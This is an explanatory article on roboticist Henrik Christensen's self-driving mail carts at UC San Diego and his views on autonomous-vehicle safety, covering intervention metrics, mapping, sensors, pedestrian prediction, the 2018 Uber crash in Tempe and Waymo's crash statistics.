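# Henrik Christensen on self-driving car safety, deployment and regulation

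## Christensen's self-driving mail carts at UC San Diego

Henrik Christensen is a Danish computer scientist who directs robotics at the University of California, San Diego (UC San Diego). Since 2018, his laboratory has built self-driving electric carts and tested them on campus among cars, scooters and students on foot. He has drawn on that work in interviews, talks and papers to explain why city driving is hard for a computer, how a company should show its vehicles are safe, and where driverless vehicles will come first.

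Christensen took his degrees at Aalborg University and was running Georgia Tech's robotics institute when UC San Diego hired him as founding director of its Contextual Robotics Institute (UC San Diego, 2016). A brochure still listed him as director in 2025 (Contextual Robotics Institute, 2025). He has edited the US National Robotics Roadmap, a strategy document that researchers present to Congress, since its 2009 edition. He was finishing the 2024 edition when he gave the fullest account of his views on self-driving vehicles, in a February 2024 talk at the University of Notre Dame released as ThinkND's *Ten Years Hence Artificial Intelligence Promise and Peril, Part 2*. A speakers' bureau profile, *Henrik I. Christensen*, credits him with co-founding the robotics company Robust.AI and the investment firm ROBO Global, among others. At Notre Dame he counted Amazon, Qualcomm, Nissan and LG among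 his laboratory's partners. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (Paz, Lai and colleagues, 2020), the laboratory's main paper on the mail carts, also mentions a joint project with TuSimple, a company developing self-driving trucks. Christensen comments in public on some of these firms, so the ties matter when weighing what he says, although he did tell the Notre Dame audience to study TuSimple's management as an example of bad decisions.

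Engineers grade driving automation from level 0, where a person does all the driving, to level 5, where the vehicle drives itself everywhere. At levels 1 and 2, the system helps with steering or speed while the driver keeps watching the road. A level 3 system does the driving but may require a person to take over, while a level 4 system needs no one to take over as long as it stays within a set area or set conditions. Companies test the higher levels with a safety driver on board, a trained person who takes control when the system fails or might be about to fail. Each takeover is called an intervention, or a disengagement by California's regulators.

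### Why the project began with mail

In November 2017 Christensen described his long-term vision as "a campus where we have no manually driven cars". UC San Diego (2017) announced that mail carts would come first, from January 2018, followed by a shuttle between the Birch Aquarium and its car park, and eventually a service to carry people from planned trolley stops to the medical centres. While companies were concentrating on highways and other easy terrain, Christensen wanted to work on the "last mile", the final stretch of a journey on crowded local streets and paths. He classes such work as micro-mobility, meaning trips of up to five miles. The Observer's *UCSD professor speaks on autonomous vehicles for micro-mobility* (2024) reports that he put these trips at 60% of all travel in the United States.

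Christensen's team carried mail before passengers because late mail does little harm. "If mail is 10 minutes late, it is all OK," he told the UCSD Guardian, the student newspaper, whereas people who are ten minutes late for class have a real complaint. He later gave two more reasons. Mail either arrives or it doesn't, which makes it harder for researchers to overstate how far the cart got. Delivering it also helped the campus, and that got the team free parking, which he considered close to impossible at a university.

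The campus was a demanding place to test the carts in some ways and an easy one in others. In *Self-Driving Mail Delivery Begins on Campus*, UC San Diego's report on the launch, Christensen likened the campus to a small city, with about 65,000 people sharing the space each day. Students change direction without warning, and he reasoned that a cart able to avoid them could operate almost anywhere. The campus also had two advantages that few cities would offer. By his count, San Diego has about 300 sunny days a year and perhaps ten wet ones, and the university has its own police district, so he could ask the chief to help him bend a rule.

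The carts were promised for January 2018 but ran about a year and a half late. The laboratory logged their deliveries in the summer and autumn of 2019.

### How a cart drives itself

The vehicle is a GEM e6, a six-seat electric cart of a kind the campus already used. *Lessons Learned From Deploying Autonomous Vehicles at UC San Diego* (Paz, Lai and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team fitted two of them with electronics that let a computer control the steering, brakes and accelerator. Each cart carried six cameras, sixteen ultrasonic sensors and a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. People had offered Christensen much nicer cars, but he preferred something he could clamp equipment to.

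The team adapted the carts' software from an open-source package called Autoware. The software has to determine several things many times a second, starting with where the cart is. Satellite positioning is too unreliable for this, so the team drove the routes in advance and merged the lidar readings into a three-dimensional map of about 3.9 miles of road. Merging the readings took a computer around 28 hours. During a mail run, the software locates the cart by finding where each new lidar scan best fits the stored map.

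The software then plans a route by searching a second map layer for the shortest path to the mail stop. This layer, annotated by hand, contains the lanes, stop lines and crosswalks, and is a pared-down version of what the industry calls an HD map. To find other road users, the software discards the lidar points that come from the road surface and groups the rest into objects, while the cameras help to tell cars from pedestrians. Hills made the road surface harder to identify, because software that assumes flat ground will mistake a rising road for an obstacle. The team therefore divided the road ahead into stretches and fitted a separate plane to each.

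A planner then picks a behaviour from a fixed list, such as driving on, following the car ahead, or stopping at a line and waiting. Finally, to carry out this behaviour, one routine steers towards a point a little way ahead on the path, and another adjusts the accelerator and brake until the actual speed matches the intended speed.

The system was not mature when the trial began. In July 2019 Paz and colleagues had tested their logic for crosswalks and intersections only in simulation, although the planned mail route had 22 crosswalks. They had also seen a cart leave its path when it took sharp corners too fast. The safety driver could override the computer with the steering wheel, the pedals or an emergency button. In practice the driver needed the wheel and pedals, because many situations left no time for any other response.

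### The 2019 trial

The safety driver was Scott Driscoll, who supervised student mail at the university. He compared the experience to an amusement park ride on which "you're learning to trust". David Paz, the graduate student who led the software work, rode along and watched the computer. The trial consisted of 24 round trips from the mail centre to Warren College (1,903 metres each) and 29 to Sixth College (1,588 metres each). In all, one cart drove 89.9 km in autonomous mode over 6.9 hours.

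An onboard device recorded every time the autonomous system went on or off, and Paz and colleagues used these data to calculate four averages. The first two are the mean distance and mean time between interventions, which are the total distance and time driven autonomously divided by the number of interventions. The other two are the mean distance and mean time that the person drove after taking over, which measure how much help the system needed each time. For a perfect system, the first two would grow without limit and the last two would fall to zero.

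| Period | Autonomous distance per intervention | Autonomous time per intervention | Manual distance per intervention | Manual time per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2019 | 414 m | 114 s | 24 m | 13 s |
| Autumn 2019 | 283 m | 84 s | 19 m | 12 s |
| Both | 380 m | 106 s | 23 m | 12 s |

Dividing 89.9 km by 380 m gives about 236 interventions. At roughly 23 m and 12 s each, Driscoll drove about 5.4 km by hand, in a little under 50 minutes. The computer therefore drove about 94% of the distance and 90% of the time. But 236 interventions over 53 round trips is between four and five per trip of less than two kilometres, and a cart that needs a person to take over that often is far from ready to run with nobody aboard. It was also no faster than a fit runner, covering 380 m in 106 s, or about 13 km/h (8 mph).

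The mean distance between interventions fell by almost a third in autumn, from 414 m to 283 m. Paz and colleagues attribute this to students moving in and starting classes, which made the roads and paths busier. That is the most likely explanation, but the paper does not rule out others. The software changed between releases, and the mix of the two routes may have changed as well. The seasonal averages also imply that about 73 of the 90 kilometres were driven in summer, so the overall figure of 380 m mostly reflects driving on a quieter campus. The figure for busy conditions, which matters more for a city, is based on only some 17 km. In the laboratory's initial tests, before the mail trial, the typical distance had been 530 m.

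Because averages do not show where a system fails, the team drew intervention maps. They divided the campus into a fine grid, counted the takeovers in each cell and divided each count by the highest one, so that the worst cell scored 1 and a cell with no takeovers scored 0. The takeovers clustered at intersections, around construction sites and on paths shared with pedestrians. Christensen said at Notre Dame that many of the intersection problems involved left turns, where drivers who saw a slow golf cart went ahead of it regardless of who had the right of way. He said another cluster came from a street near student housing where parked cars left a single lane, and the cart could not tell that someone was about to enter from the far end.

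One hot spot for takeovers was near Warren College, where the route passes between metal bollards that leave about 11 cm on either side of the cart. Driscoll often had to take the wheel to get through. These takeovers count the same in the totals as those that kept the cart from hitting a pedestrian.

### Why a raw count of disengagements misleads

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements every year. Paz and colleagues object that most of the published reports do not relate the count to distance or time. Five disengagements might have happened over 10 miles or over 10,000, and a company that tests more will tend to report more, so the raw count is a poor guide to which system is better.

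Dividing by distance fixes part of this, but it does not account for differences between roads, which can be large, as the two mail routes show. Paz and colleagues distinguish regular roads, with marked lanes and clear rules on right of way, from "dynamic" ones such as alleys and walkways, where a vehicle has to negotiate with whoever is there. Dynamic stretches made up 22% of the trip to Warren College and 58% of the trip to Sixth College, although the trips were of similar length. A company could raise its mean distance between interventions just by moving its tests to a freeway, so Paz and colleagues want separate benchmarks for each type of road. However, they broke down their own intervention rates only by season, so their trial does not yet provide the comparison they recommend.

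Interventions also depend on the safety driver, and the trial provides little evidence of how much. The same driver performed every intervention, which kept the judgement consistent across the two seasons, but with the same software a more nervous driver would have taken over sooner and more often, and a bolder one less. The figures come from one vehicle at low speed in mild weather, and 90 km is far too short to measure crash rates. Still, they provide an honest 2019 baseline for one cart on two difficult routes, which is more than most companies were publishing.

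The paper is a better source for the trial's numbers than Christensen's later, looser account. At Notre Dame he described six months of daily deliveries, but the paper reports four months and 53 logged round trips, well short of one per working day. The second cart may have made runs that aren't in the published data.

### Angry drivers and a union rule

To obey traffic law, the team programmed the carts to make a full three-second stop at every stop line, which annoyed other drivers. "In California, we don't stop at stop lines!" Christensen said in NBC 7 San Diego's *UC San Diego Rolls Out Self-Driving Mail Delivery Cars*, adding that people honked at the cart and made gestures. He gave the legal requirement as three seconds in 2019 and two seconds in 2024. California's vehicle code requires a full stop but sets no minimum duration, so the carts were somewhat stricter than the law.

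His students suggested letting the cart roll through as everybody else did, but Christensen refused. Instead, the team put a notice on the back saying that the vehicle was experimental and to expect erratic driving. By his account, that ended the trouble. This is an anecdote, with no count of honks before and after, but the cart's driving hadn't changed, which suggests that people will put up with a good deal of caution once they know the reason for it.

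The other lesson was about labour. Only a union member may handle mail on the campus, which Christensen found out after he had designed the project around mail. When the safety driver unloaded at a stop, Paz could only watch, because a graduate student was not allowed to help. Christensen thought it already feasible for a cart to park against a building and push its mailbox through the door, but the rule would still have required a union member to be there. Even a flawless cart would therefore have needed an employee on board, which would have removed much of the saving that people expect from driverless delivery.

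### The scooter, and what still runs

The campus has two trolley stations, and most passengers get off between 0.7 and 1 mile from their destination. Many ride a rented electric scooter to their lecture hall and leave it outside, where the scooters pile up. To address this, Christensen's laboratory next turned to a scooter that could return itself. He proposed that a person would ride it to class in the ordinary way, and it would then drive itself back to the station, or to a charging point when the battery ran low. It has three wheels because he did not want to spend effort on balance, and it can travel slowly, at five miles an hour, on the empty return trip. He also imagined that students who own one could rent it to the university while they are in class.

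The problem is a sensible choice because an empty scooter at walking or jogging pace can do far less damage than a car, and a late return hurts almost nobody. The same reasoning put mail before passengers. It is harder to tell how far the project has progressed, but there is no public sign of a fleet that returns itself to the station. UC San Diego's *Self-driving vehicles for delivery and micro-transit* (2023) gave autumn 2023 as the target for the first roll-out. In February 2024 Christensen said that the team had just begun to operate the scooter, but he showed no video, explaining that he was still trying to patent parts of it. In January 2026 the Autonomous Vehicle Laboratory's *Vehicles* page listed the electronics and physical controls as complete and the self-driving software as still in development, though the page is undated and may have been out of date by then.

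The carts have lasted better, at least as a research project. The university described them in 2023 as a common sight on campus, and in April 2026 the Autonomous Vehicle Laboratory's *Team* page listed five students on a project named AGILE, which is building self-driving software for a golf cart on campus. Others were working on combining radar with cameras and on predicting where road users will go. In August 2026 the laboratory still gave its aim as self-driving cars for mail delivery and short passenger trips on campus. It is less clear whether a cart still delivers mail. The laboratory's *Research Projects* page, also undated, lists two vehicles in active use, but the missions it describes date from summer 2019. None of the laboratory's pages from 2026 mentions a current mail run or a passenger service from the trolley stations.

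## Why city streets are hard for self-driving vehicles

Christensen's example of an easy road is the highway, where he calls driving a one-dimensional problem because all the traffic goes the same way and there are no scooters. On a city street, a car has to know where the lanes lead, detect people in any light and predict what they will do next, often from cues that no traffic code mentions. In early 2024, he thought commercial cars were fairly good at detecting other cars and the road layout, but that almost none coped well with pedestrians.

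### Maps that go out of date

Most self-driving companies depend on HD maps, which record every lane and every permitted path through an intersection. In ThinkND's recording, Christensen said he tried to buy an HD map of the campus from a company in nearby Carlsbad, which told him that none existed and that it could send somebody in five or six years. He added that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had needed six months to map lower Manhattan, and that such a map is out of date six months later.

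Christensen's team made its own map by hand, but construction then made it obsolete. *OSM vs HD Maps* (Liao, Doshi and colleagues, 2023) compares the campus in 2021 with the same area about two years later, when the lane markings and parts of the road network had changed, including a freeway junction that had become a roundabout. *MP3* (Casas, Sadat and Urtasun, 2021), a paper from Uber's self-driving division, also describes HD maps as hard to scale, partly because of their cost and partly because the car must locate itself to within centimetres everywhere it goes.

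The laboratory responded by having software draw the map. *Probabilistic Semantic Mapping for Urban Autonomous Driving Applications* (Paz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural network to label each pixel of a camera image as road, crosswalk, lane marking, sidewalk and so on. A flat image doesn't show how far away a pixel is, so the software takes a lidar map of the area, calculates where each lidar point would appear in the image, and gives the point the label of the nearest pixel. It then places the labelled points on an overhead grid with cells 20 cm wide.

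The network makes mistakes, so a single cell collects conflicting labels as the car moves. For each cell the software keeps a probability for every possible label, and updates it after each new reading:

new probability of a label ∝ chance of this reading if the label is right × old probability

The software estimates the chance of each reading from the network's record of errors on other images. If the network often mistakes lane paint for plain road, a reading of "road" is only weak evidence against paint. Another version also used the strength of the lidar reflection, since white paint reflects more light than asphalt, but this helped little once the software had the error record.

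Paz and colleagues tested the method on 1.1 km of campus against their hand-made map. Using the error record, instead of treating all errors as equally likely, raised accuracy from 18% to 65% for lane markings and from 58% to 70% for crosswalks, but lowered it from 80% to 71% for the road surface. The resulting map is a useful first draft for a human mapmaker, but a car could not safely rely on it because it gets almost a third of the crosswalk area wrong.

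Christensen said in 2024 that his team could produce such maps "on the fly", with less computing power than a phone has. However, the published method used a lidar map from an earlier drive, because single scans from the cart's 16-beam lidar were too sparse to cover the road at a distance. The laboratory had removed most of the hand labelling, but somebody still had to drive down each street beforehand. The method would not have solved the problem in one of his own examples, an attempt to drive from Italy to Hong Kong in which the car had no map for 80% of the way.

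The follow-up, *TridentNetV2* (Paz, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), combined the automatic map with a rough route from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain, and trained a network to plan the next 30 metres. The network's paths differed from the one a person had driven by 35 cm on average over the first half and by 2.3 m at the far end. At intersections the error at the far end rose to 3.1 m, and about one path in ten strayed onto a sidewalk or into vegetation. Christensen told his audience that the laboratory's maps kept the car within about four inches (10 cm) of a good line, which is much better than these results. The error at the far end matters less, though, because the network can plan again in six milliseconds and the car drives only the first part of each path.

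More recent work with Nissan doesn't need the earlier drive. In *Using Language and Road Manuals to Inform Map Reconstruction for Autonomous Driving*, Tumu, Christensen and colleagues (2025) predict the lanes from camera images and OpenStreetMap. They add clues from text, such as whether a road's name ends in "Avenue" or "Expressway", and the lane widths that California's highway design manual prescribes. The text improved the score for how lanes connect by 16%, but only from 0.060 to 0.069, where 1 is perfect. They also trained and tested the system on the same two scenes, with 64 frames in all, so the result can't show that it works on unfamiliar streets. They cite better evidence from other groups, who found that software for predicting traffic did about as well with automatically drawn maps as with HD maps, and in one case better.

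Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has kept making detailed maps. In February 2025 it was sending a few manually driven cars around San Diego, and Christensen explained in GovTech's *Waymo Testing Self-Driving Cars in San Diego Neighborhoods* that they were collecting data for a map far more detailed than an ordinary car's. By then Waymo was running robotaxis around the clock in parts of San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin. Christensen is right that mapping slows expansion, because each new city has to be mapped separately. He had also called HD maps unviable, but the most successful company in the field was using detailed maps every day. A large fleet that drives the same streets daily can detect changes quickly, which a laboratory with two carts could not do.

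### Cameras, radar and lidar

Christensen combines several types of sensor because they fail in different conditions. A camera can distinguish paint from asphalt, but it struggles in the dark or when facing a low sun. Lidar supplies its own light and measures distance precisely, but its pulses often hit only one side of a car. Paz and colleagues found in 2019 that their software could not estimate the car's width when this happened. Radar gives a coarser picture but works well in fog and snow.

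Christensen therefore rejects Elon Musk's view that cameras alone are enough for Tesla's cars. He said Musk should come to Stockholm, where Christensen used to live and where snow can turn the whole scene white. Software that finds lanes and kerbs in an image relies on contrast, and a white scene has very little.

Christensen doesn't think lidar will last. He considers its range too short and its performance in snow too poor, and he expects cameras and radar to dominate within about ten years, partly because of cost. In volume, he said, a camera can cost $1 and the computing power to process its images another $9, so an engineer in doubt can add two more. He is not a neutral party, because Qualcomm, which sells such hardware, is a partner of his laboratory and gives its name to his professorship.

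Paz and colleagues in his laboratory also tried to place the camera's labels on the ground without lidar. They assumed that the road was flat, which badly distorted the map on hills and at intersections. Other methods of judging depth from cameras exist and have improved since 2020, but a car without lidar needs one that works on every road.

The robotaxis on the road don't yet match Christensen's ten-year forecast about lidar, which runs until 2034. In the sixth-generation vehicle it presented in August 2024, Waymo cut the cameras from 29 to 13 but the lidars only from five to four, and kept all six radars. Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with cameras alone, leaving out the radar that Christensen wants to keep. Austin seldom gets snow, so success there would not refute his objection. So far, the evidence supports his case for combining sensors better than his prediction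 about lidar.

### Predicting twelve seconds ahead

Christensen says a person can take up to 12 seconds to walk across an intersection, so a car must predict 12 seconds ahead. He also said that before a car sets off, it must predict whether other vehicles will stay at their stop lines long enough for it to enter and leave the intersection. In 2024 he said his system could predict six seconds ahead.

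That figure probably comes from experiments by Liao and colleagues, who trained a network to forecast where road users would go over the next six seconds. They used Argoverse 2, a public collection of recordings from six American cities. The network made six guesses for each road user, and the researchers scored only the best one. They compared forecasts made with an HD map, with OpenStreetMap and with no map.

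| Map | Average error after six seconds | Cases off by more than 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| HD map | 1.88 m | 28% |
| OpenStreetMap | 2.24 m | 32% |
| None | 4.12 m | 47% |

The forecasts stop at six seconds because the recordings end there, so that limit doesn't show that they are reliable up to that point. Even with the best map, more than a quarter of the forecasts were off by over two metres, enough to put a car in the wrong lane. The scoring is also generous because it counts only the best of six guesses, and a car on the road can't know which one that is. Christensen's statement that his team was halfway there is therefore optimistic, especially since errors grow with time, which will make the second six seconds harder than the first.

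The network's predictions were nearly as accurate with OpenStreetMap as with the HD map, which supports Christensen's view that a car can do without an HD map. They were this accurate only after Liao and colleagues extended the map data from 100 to 125 metres around each road user and added markers for intersections. In one example where the marker was missing, the network failed to predict that a car would turn. The choice of map hardly mattered for pedestrians and cyclists, because people on foot don't follow lanes. Better maps will therefore do little to improve predictions for the road users who worry Christensen most.

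The 12-second target is probably too strict. A car checks its surroundings about ten times a second and can brake when someone does something unexpected, so it rarely needs an accurate forecast of the full 12 seconds. Long forecasts matter most when stopping halfway is dangerous, as in a left turn across oncoming traffic. Waymo's cars were already crossing city intersections without a driver when Christensen set the target, so either they could predict that far ahead or they didn't need to.

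To predict what people will do, the software also has to see them. On a crowded campus path, people constantly block one another from view, and the software has to remember someone who has disappeared behind somebody else. Late in the afternoon, the sun shines straight into the cameras. Christensen's team tracks each person's body as a simple skeleton of joints and slows the cart when the software is unsure. It has also turned to game theory for moving through crowds. Slowing down is not always enough, as on the single-lane street near student housing.

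### Gestures and unwritten rules

Christensen showed his audience two cyclists at an intersection who waved for the cart to go first. The cart could not recognise the gesture, and he said traffic law would not have let it go anyway, so it could only wait for them to leave. In another scene, a road worker held up a "slow" sign next to a stop sign, and the software could not decide which to obey. Elsewhere, roadworks had left only one lane open, and a car that stopped there would have blocked it. People resolve such conflicts by understanding why each sign is there, which is much harder than recognising the sign.

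Local habits raise a similar problem. In GovTech's article, Christensen mentioned jaywalking in San Diego's Gaslamp District and the "California stop", in which drivers roll slowly through a stop sign. He also spoke of learning the "ethics of different neighborhoods". His carts made full stops, which annoyed the drivers behind them. A self-driving car also has to anticipate drivers who roll through stop signs, which is harder than obeying the law, and how often drivers do this varies from place to place.

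Waymo has dealt with part of this through the way its cars move. Ryan Powell, its head of user experience, told the IIT Institute of Design that the cars needed to be somewhat assertive in San Francisco's dense traffic. At a four-way stop, they now edge forward to show they are ready to go. The car doesn't have to understand a wave to do this, but it still has to judge how others respond.

### Drivers disguised as car seats

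Christensen doubts that people check a driver's eyes before crossing or pulling out, though many believe they do. He bases this on a campus experiment in which students drove around for three months dressed as car seats, looking out through netting in the headrest. He said the apparently empty car made no statistically significant difference to the traffic.

He gave no sample size and did not say what the team had measured, and there seems to be no published paper with those statistics. He may have been describing a project that UC San Diego's Design Lab ran with Nissan from November 2015 to March 2017, which is the closest match. In the Design Lab's *Using Wizard-of-Oz Techniques to Explore Pedestrian Communication with Autonomous Vehicles*, a team member recounts how the lead researcher, Colleen Emmenegger, wore a home-made "seat suit" and drove around campus, La Jolla and a San Diego suburb.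 Most pedestrians crossed as usual, and some waved at what looked like an empty seat. Drivers at four-way stops behaved similarly. But the study was exploratory and made no statistical comparison. In *Human-Vehicle Interfaces* (2017), a paper from the same project, Risto, Emmenegger and colleagues drew on observations of ordinary traffic and concluded that people coordinate mainly through how vehicles move.

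In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues at Stanford (2016) had earlier used a similar costume to hide the driver of a Volkswagen with a lidar on its roof and stickers saying it was autonomous. They studied 67 people who encountered the car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver but still dealt with the car smoothly, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to step out.

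One likely reason is that people can seldom see the driver anyway. AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019), in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, showed volunteers photographs of a car at six distances and in nine kinds of light. Two-thirds of the volunteers had said they try to make eye contact when they cross, but they couldn't tell where the driver was looking in 91% of answers at 15 metres and 60% at five metres. AlAdawy and colleagues also cite a contrary experiment with a dummy steering wheel, in which many pedestrians said they would not cross in front of a driverless car because nobody had confirmed seeing them. What people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they do in the street, but their answers suggest that an empty seat can still make them uneasy.

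Together, the studies support Christensen's claim for pedestrians and approaching cars. They provide less support for what he said about drivers looking at each other, since drivers waiting at a four-way stop are closer together and have more time to look. All the costume tests hid the driver's face, but a person was still driving, with a person's small hesitations and nudges. If people respond mainly to movement, a computer has to get that movement right, and the costume tests can't show whether it does.

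### Keeping faces out of the data

A vehicle that tracks pedestrians well enough to avoid them can also record where they go. Christensen pointed out that he could use his carts to find out which students had come to class. He said his laboratory therefore anonymises its recordings and never stores any part of an image that shows a face.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Human Identity Anonymization using Pose Estimation*, describe how the laboratory finds the faces. An ordinary face detector often misses people who are far away, partly hidden or wearing a mask. The team added software that locates a person's shoulders and hips and places a box where the head should be, scaled to the length of the torso. On video from busy campus walkways, the face detector alone missed 247 of 1,912 faces. The two methods together missed 51, all with heads no more than 40 pixels across. False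 alarms rose from 551 to about 2,500, but many of these were real people too distant to recognise, and blurring them does no harm.

The better method was too slow to run live. It processed about four images a second, while the laboratory's cameras recorded about 13, so Zhang and colleagues recommend using it on recordings afterwards. That means storing footage with the original faces for a while, which conflicts with Christensen's rule unless the team had made the software much faster by 2024. The face detector alone was fast enough, at 18 images a second, but it missed about one face in eight.

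Missed faces remain a problem in *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (2026), which describes a similar trade-off. Searching for faces less than eight pixels across finds a few more but multiplies the false alarms by about five. Even perfect blurring would only partly address Christensen's concern, because somebody who knows a student's timetable could still recognize the student by their clothes and the route they take every Tuesday morning.

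## How safety should be shown, and who answers for failures

Computer scientists often report that a system is right 98% or 99% of the time, and Christensen thinks such figures sound much better than they are. In the Notre Dame talk released by ThinkND, he said that a system with 99% reliability fails for 15 minutes every day. That is roughly correct for a vehicle that runs all day, since 1% of 24 hours is 14.4 minutes. He also said that he uses his own car 2% of the time, which is about half an hour a day. At 99% reliability, the car would fail for about 17 seconds of that half hour, which is still far too long if it happens at a crosswalk.

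The argument shows that a percentage that impresses a conference can be useless on a road, but it does not define failure. Seventeen seconds could be one long lapse at an intersection, or hundreds of misread camera images that the next image corrects. A car that pulls over because its software is confused has also failed, usually without hurting anyone. If failures are crashes, the standard is much stricter. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on the streets where its robotaxis operate, so they complete 99.9996% of miles without one. For crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, the figure is 99.99998%. Christensen is right that a car needs "many more nines", but how many depends on what counts as a failure.

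He hopes to get there by combining sensors and methods. If a camera and a radar each failed independently 1% of the time, both would be out at the same time for only about nine seconds a day. Real failures are not fully independent, because the same software error can spoil the readings of both.

### Handing control back to a person

A human driver can take over from the computer only with enough warning. In a 2018 Uproxx interview, *A Robotics Expert Answers All Of Our Questions About Driverless Cars*, Christensen said that people typically need 12 to 20 seconds to do so, in which time a car at 45 mph travels 240 to 400 metres. He gave no source for the range, and it must apply to people who have stopped watching the road, since the safety driver on his mail carts had to react at once. It is therefore mainly an argument against level 3 cars, which would have to predict their own failures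 at least 12 seconds ahead, twice as far as Christensen's system could predict in 2024.

More reliable software can make this problem worse. According to Christensen, some systems in 2018 needed the driver every ten minutes and others every two hours, and he expected people to grow complacent as the gaps lengthened. When Uproxx asked whether he would put his family in a driverless car, he said he wasn't ready to yet. He thought nobody had found the right balance between a car that needs help too often to be useful and one that has too many accidents to be safe. Six years later he said that some people would sooner trust a teenage daughter to a self-driving car than to an Uber driver they knew nothing about, but he didn't say whether he was one of them.

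### The 2018 death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Christensen blamed the death on a badly chosen threshold. He told Uproxx that a car can't stop for every small shadow, so engineers have to decide how small an object the car should stop for, and that in this case the value was "clearly set too low". He presumably meant that the car's sensitivity was too low, since a lower size limit would have made it stop more often.

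He spoke well before the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, finished its work. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a different explanation. The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from more than 100 metres away. The software then repeatedly reclassified her.

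| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
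| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed her label, it stopped using its record of where she had been. Without that record it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road, so it treated her either as stationary or as traffic moving along a lane. It never labeled her a pedestrian, because Uber's design didn't account for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and it then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to keep false alarms from making its cars brake hard unnecessarily. It relied on the human operator to step in, but the car didn't warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

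Christensen was right that engineers trade missed hazards against false alarms, and the one-second delay is a clear example. But the main technical fault was in prediction. The woman was large enough to stop for, and a different size threshold would not have saved her. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres away. By a rough calculation, braking within Uber's own limits would have stopped it in a little over 40 metres.

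His explanation also left out the people involved. The operator was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and the NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It added that Uber had assessed risks and supervised its operators poorly, and that Arizona had overseen the tests too loosely. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the self-driving system was on. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

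Uber's fleet had already driven that 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles in all, and the fault was still there.

### How many miles prove a car safe

Half a million miles is very little when the event in question is a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock worked out how much driving it would take in a 2016 study for RAND, an American research organisation. People in the United States were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a self-driving fleet were exactly that dangerous, the chance of it driving *n* miles without a death would be roughly

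e^(−*rn*), where *r* is 1.09 per 100 million miles.

This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, which makes *n* about 275 million miles. A fleet that drives this far without a death has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than the average human driver. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an account of the study, gives the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. A single death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

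Christensen's laboratory started from this result. Paz and colleagues cite Kalra and Paddock and count interventions as a way to measure progress in the meantime.

Safety engineers have since criticized the argument. In a December 2025 exchange, Phil Koopman called the paper dated and said later work had explored the limits of such calculations. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complained that the paper ignored two aerospace papers published almost 25 years earlier. The formula assumes an unchanging car, but companies keep updating their software, and a new release could introduce a fault that none of the earlier miles would reveal.

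Injuries are far more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. By the same formula, about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars have a rate no higher than that.

### Waymo's record with pedestrians

Waymo has now driven enough miles to test Christensen's early 2024 view of how commercial self-driving cars handle pedestrians, at least for its own fleet. A peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving and, according to Waymo's summary, found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 93 crashes that injured pedestrians and 65 that injured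 cyclists, while Waymo's cars had seven and nine.

Waymo calculates the expected numbers from police crash records and mileage for the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes. If this correction is too large, it exaggerates Waymo's safety advantage. But without it, the expected pedestrian crashes would fall from 93 to about 63, and Waymo's seven would still be almost 90% fewer.

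The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its researchers took the crash reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator and counted only crashes that an ordinary person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, and in 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, on a small sample, Waymo did 4% worse. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies count different crashes over different periods, but the gap is a good reason not to quote "90% safer" as a general result.

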